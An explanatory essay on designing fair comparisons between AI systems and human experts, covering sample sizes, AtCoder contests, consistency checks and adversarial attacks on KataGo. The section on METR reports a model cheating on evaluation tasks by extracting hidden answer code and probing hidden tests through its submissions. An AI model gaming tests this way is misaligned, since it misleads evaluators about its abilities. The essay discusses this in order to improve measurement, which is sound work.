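### Setting up the comparison

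The organiser should first publish a claim specific enough to be proved false. "Our system is better at sales" is too vague. A testable version would be "Our system earns more revenue per lead, after subtracting 90 days of refunds, than each of this company's five best sellers." The same document should fix the number of attempts, the margin that would count as success, and how to handle crashes, missing data and cheating.

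The human participants should be the best available, and part of their pay should depend on their results, since an expert on a flat fee may stop once the work is respectable. The organiser also has to describe them. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks for a human score only if the designers explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for the statistical uncertainty in the human score, which a report can easily omit when it concentrates on the machine's score.

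The system and the human experts should have the same time, tools and information. Where this makes little sense, for example because the machine finishes in a minute and the person needs a day, the organiser should test several budgets and report the cost of each. Sakana AI's agent won a contest against 804 human participants on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. The company reported that the computing cost $1,300, which readers can compare with the cost of a good programmer's time.

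A computer should assign the cases at random, so that neither the system nor the experts get the easier ones. If people judge the results, they shouldn't know who produced them. Removing the names may not be enough, because AI writing often differs from human writing in length and style. The organiser can check this by asking the judges to guess the source of each piece. If they are right, say, 80% of the time, their scores may partly reflect what they think of AI, and a measure that needs no judge, such as revenue or running time, would be better.

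The tasks have to be new and private, so that developers can't train or tune the system on them. The rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* also guard against tuning during the contest. Contestants see provisional scores, but the final ranking uses different inputs, so a program that does well only on the provisional inputs will drop.

The organiser should then repeat the test with other tasks and other experts, and run the system several times on the same task to see how much its results vary. Repetition matters most for detecting rare, serious mistakes. If a system makes none in 300 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

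The last step is to report the gap in units that mean something to the people who will use the result. A hospital can do more with "four fewer missed cancers per 1,000 scans" than with a difference of 0.03 on a statistical index. Money and hours of expert time are also good units for many jobs.

### How many cases a test needs

Small tests often can't detect the differences that matter. Suppose the best human sellers convert 10% of leads and the company hopes its AI converts 12%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two conversion rates, the number of leads needed in each group is about

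7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The sum in brackets is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the test needs about 3,840 leads per group. If each seller took 62 calls a week, as the telephone agents in the knowledge-sharing experiment did, five sellers would need about 12 weeks to handle one group.

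Halving the difference to be detected requires almost four times as many leads. Distinguishing a rate of 11% from one of 10% takes about 14,750 leads per group. If a company stopped at 500 per group and saw 12% for the AI and 10% for the humans, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly four points either way, so the AI might be anywhere from two points worse to six points better.

The formula also assumes that the human group has one fixed conversion rate. If the claim is about top sellers in general, the five in the test are a sample, and they may be better or worse than top sellers on average. If the true rates of top sellers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the chance of detecting the two-point difference with 3,840 leads per group falls from 80% to about 53%. Even an unlimited number of leads would raise it only to about 85%. To raise it further, the organiser would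 have to recruit more sellers or limit the claim to these five.

### The AtCoder finals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Tokyo for some of the world's best competitive programmers, met more of these conditions than most comparisons do. In the heuristic division, everyone writes a program for the same open-ended problem, and the highest-scoring program wins. In 2025 an OpenAI model competed against 12 people for ten hours. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model worked entirely on its own and under the same rules as the human contestants.

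The model led for most of the day, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. He finished with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts the margin at 9.5% and reports that he was "completely exhausted" afterwards. Both had the same time limit, but ten hours without a break is harder on a person than on a machine.

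Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes a 2026 contest that an OpenAI system won easily, even though the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help humans. The contest ran over two days, with no submissions allowed overnight. A person who finished ahead of everyone, including the AI, would have earned 1.6 million yen.

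It is hard to tell from the points how large the win was, because scores on an invented problem have no fixed relation to skill. A 10% higher score might take ten minutes or ten days of extra work. It is more useful to estimate how much extra time people would need to catch up. Psyho guessed a few days or longer, but warned against relying on the exact figure. The organisers could have measured this time by letting the finalists keep working until somebody caught up.

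A day later, the OpenAI system also won the algorithm division, where each problem has an exact solution. In seven hours, it solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives its score as 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. The system had no internet access and took about three hours to solve one of the hardest problems.

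First place alone would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because an AI exactly as good as each of 12 finalists would still win about one contest in 13. Nearly doubling the best human score is much harder to attribute to luck. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, another OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, which no human team managed. Together, these results are good evidence that AI is superhuman at contest programming, but much weaker evidence about ordinary software work, where part of the job is finding out what the customer wants. OpenAI also sponsored the AtCoder event. Its system there used extra software to spend more computing on each problem, so a full comparison would have to include the cost.

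### Judging work that experts can't grade

AtCoder's computers could score every program, no matter how it was written. Many other tests rely on expert judges, which stops working once the system is better than the judges. A grandmaster, for example, can't reliably tell whether a chess program's strange move is a mistake.

Where possible, the organiser should score answers against outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true, because this needs no expert judgment. Luck affects each outcome, so the test needs many cases. Using old cases whose outcomes are known but unpublished, like the scans suggested for testing radiology systems, can avoid years of waiting.

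In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a system can supply a proof with its answer. Software such as Lean checks every step, so the person running the test doesn't need to be able to find or even follow the proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. As with OpenAI's bound on matrix multiplication, the part that a computer has checked may be narrower than the claim in the headline.

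When neither outcomes nor proofs are available, a tester can look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes asking a system related questions whose correct answers must obey a simple rule. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The tester needs no knowledge of football to see this, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

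Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect either player's chances, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. They generated 200,000 such positions. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. In one position from a master game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move Leela had recommended.

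Such failures are rare, and random testing finds only some of them. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many by evolving positions towards larger contradictions. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program can therefore be much better than every human and still make errors that a beginner could recognise.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions between forecasts by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them. Suppose an AI gives each of two candidates for the same office a 60% chance of winning and will bet at those odds. A trader can sell it a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. The paper applied this measure to ten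 logical rules and found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for rules about conditional probabilities, but some other rules hardly predicted accuracy.

The correlation makes consistency a useful early warning for forecasts that won't resolve for years, but it is a poor target for training. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules they had adjusted for, but no more accurate. A forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything about politics, for example by giving every candidate in an election the same chance.

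Recent forecasting systems still contradict themselves. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) asked a forecaster running on GPT-5.1 about related events separately, then tried several ways of reconciling the answers. One method, a language model without special training, removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. The paper's own method trains a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before changing it. It removed 82–90% of the contradictions and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from evidence the forecaster had found for one question but not used for another.

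Consistency checks can disprove a claim that a system is always right, but they can't show that it is better than experts, because experts contradict themselves too. To compare the two, the organiser should give both the same sets of questions, with related questions far enough apart that people don't remember their earlier answers.

### A weakness that ordinary opponents miss

The calculation for rare mistakes assumes that cases arrive at random, but an opponent looking for mistakes can make them much more common. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained a second program only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play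 well above the level of the best humans.

The second program was bad enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged, often while KataGo still estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%. A Go expert on the research team studied the games, learned the strategy and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

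KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Years of ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that a system has no such flaw.

Repairs have proved difficult. KataGo's developer added examples of the losing positions to its training, and the original strategy almost stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new opponents against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 91% of its games against the strongest version from the end of 2023, though it won less often when KataGo searched further ahead.

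They also tried two repairs of their own. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version lost very few games to earlier attackers, but a new attacker beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search setting, after using less than 5% as much computing. Second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and similar strategies still won. Their tests cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024, so they don't show how a current version would do.

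KataGo is superhuman against people who play normal Go, but it loses to someone who has studied its weakness. A report of its strength therefore has to include the kind of opponent. The weakness also shows that KataGo is far from perfect play, despite its record against professionals.

A system's weaknesses matter more when people can choose cases that exploit them. Nobody can do this to a weather forecasting model, but customers will look for phrases that make an AI seller offer larger discounts, and fraudsters will look for transactions that a detection system misses. When people can choose cases this way, the organiser should pay a separate group of experts to attack the system for several weeks, with a large reward for a method that works repeatedly. The report should state how long they took and how much computing they used. The claim that a system exceeds human experts is stronger if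 nobody can beat it after months of well-paid attempts than if it has only won ordinary games.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

If a system cheats on a test, the results can be almost impossible to interpret. METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people ten hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking.

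| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The three results differ by a factor of more than 20, although the model's behaviour was the same. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

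METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Depending on which row of the table they saw, someone could have reported either steady progress or an enormous jump. The false kernel speedups came from the same kind of behaviour, but the organisers could time the kernel again. For long tasks, the best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected attempts. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the instructions for the rerun should state clearly which methods are forbidden. If a rerun is impossible, the report should give the result under every reasonable rule. Readers can rely on the result if it hardly changes,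 but should treat it as unknown if it changes as much as this one did.

### What follows a real crossing

If a system has passed human experts, the effects should show up outside the test. Developers can choose a favourable benchmark, but they have much less control over what experts do in the following years.

When a system has passed human experts, one effect is that their help stops improving its results. An organiser can test this by comparing the system alone with experts using the same system on the same budget. If the experts still improve the results, the system lacks a skill they have, even if it beats them when they work alone. By this standard, AI hasn't clearly passed kernel specialists, since a person's questions seem to have helped KernelSeek get out of dead ends. AI looks closer to passing experts in contest programming. Finalists in the 2026 AtCoder heuristic contest could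 reportedly use language models to write code for their own ideas, and they still lost. That was only a partial test, because they could not use the models to help think of ideas.

Experts also start to learn from the system. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and his colleagues published a study of 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo. Moves that nobody had played before in the same position also became better and more common.

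Players had plateaued for a long time before 2016, but they had not reached the limit of the game, or even of what people could learn. One weakness of the study is that a program judged the moves, so players who merely copied programs would score well. The rise in new moves suggests that players did more than memorise a few openings, but it doesn't rule out copying.

Whether experts can learn from a system is an imperfect test of whether it has surpassed them. Experts can pick up ideas from a system that is weaker than they are overall, and some superhuman methods may be impossible for people to use. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, for example, coaching hardly helped elite debaters against an AI that wrote much faster than they could.

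A system that is far ahead of human experts should also win when they are given a large advantage. Chess programs can give strong players a pawn or more, and the AtCoder finalists might have needed several extra days to match the AI. A win despite a large handicap is hard to attribute to luck, and if the handicap a system can overcome keeps growing, the system is still improving, even once it wins every even contest. But KataGo lost to someone who knew its weakness, despite starting with a nine-stone advantage, so the human opponents should have time to study the system first.

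Superhuman work may not look astonishing. The forum post *Near-mode thinking on AI* suggests that a superhuman juggling robot would just juggle a couple more balls than a person can, and throw them a bit higher and more accurately. A superhuman chess player looks slightly further ahead and makes slightly fewer errors, and a superhuman programmer might write ordinary code with fewer bugs.

Small differences of this kind add up over a long task, as in the simplified game with 100 decisions. If a single mistake ruins a 50-step task, an expert who gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36% of such tasks, while a system that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes 78%. A judge comparing single steps would usually see two correct pieces of work and might rate the expert and the system as equal. The organiser should therefore test whole tasks wherever possible, even if that means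 testing fewer of them.
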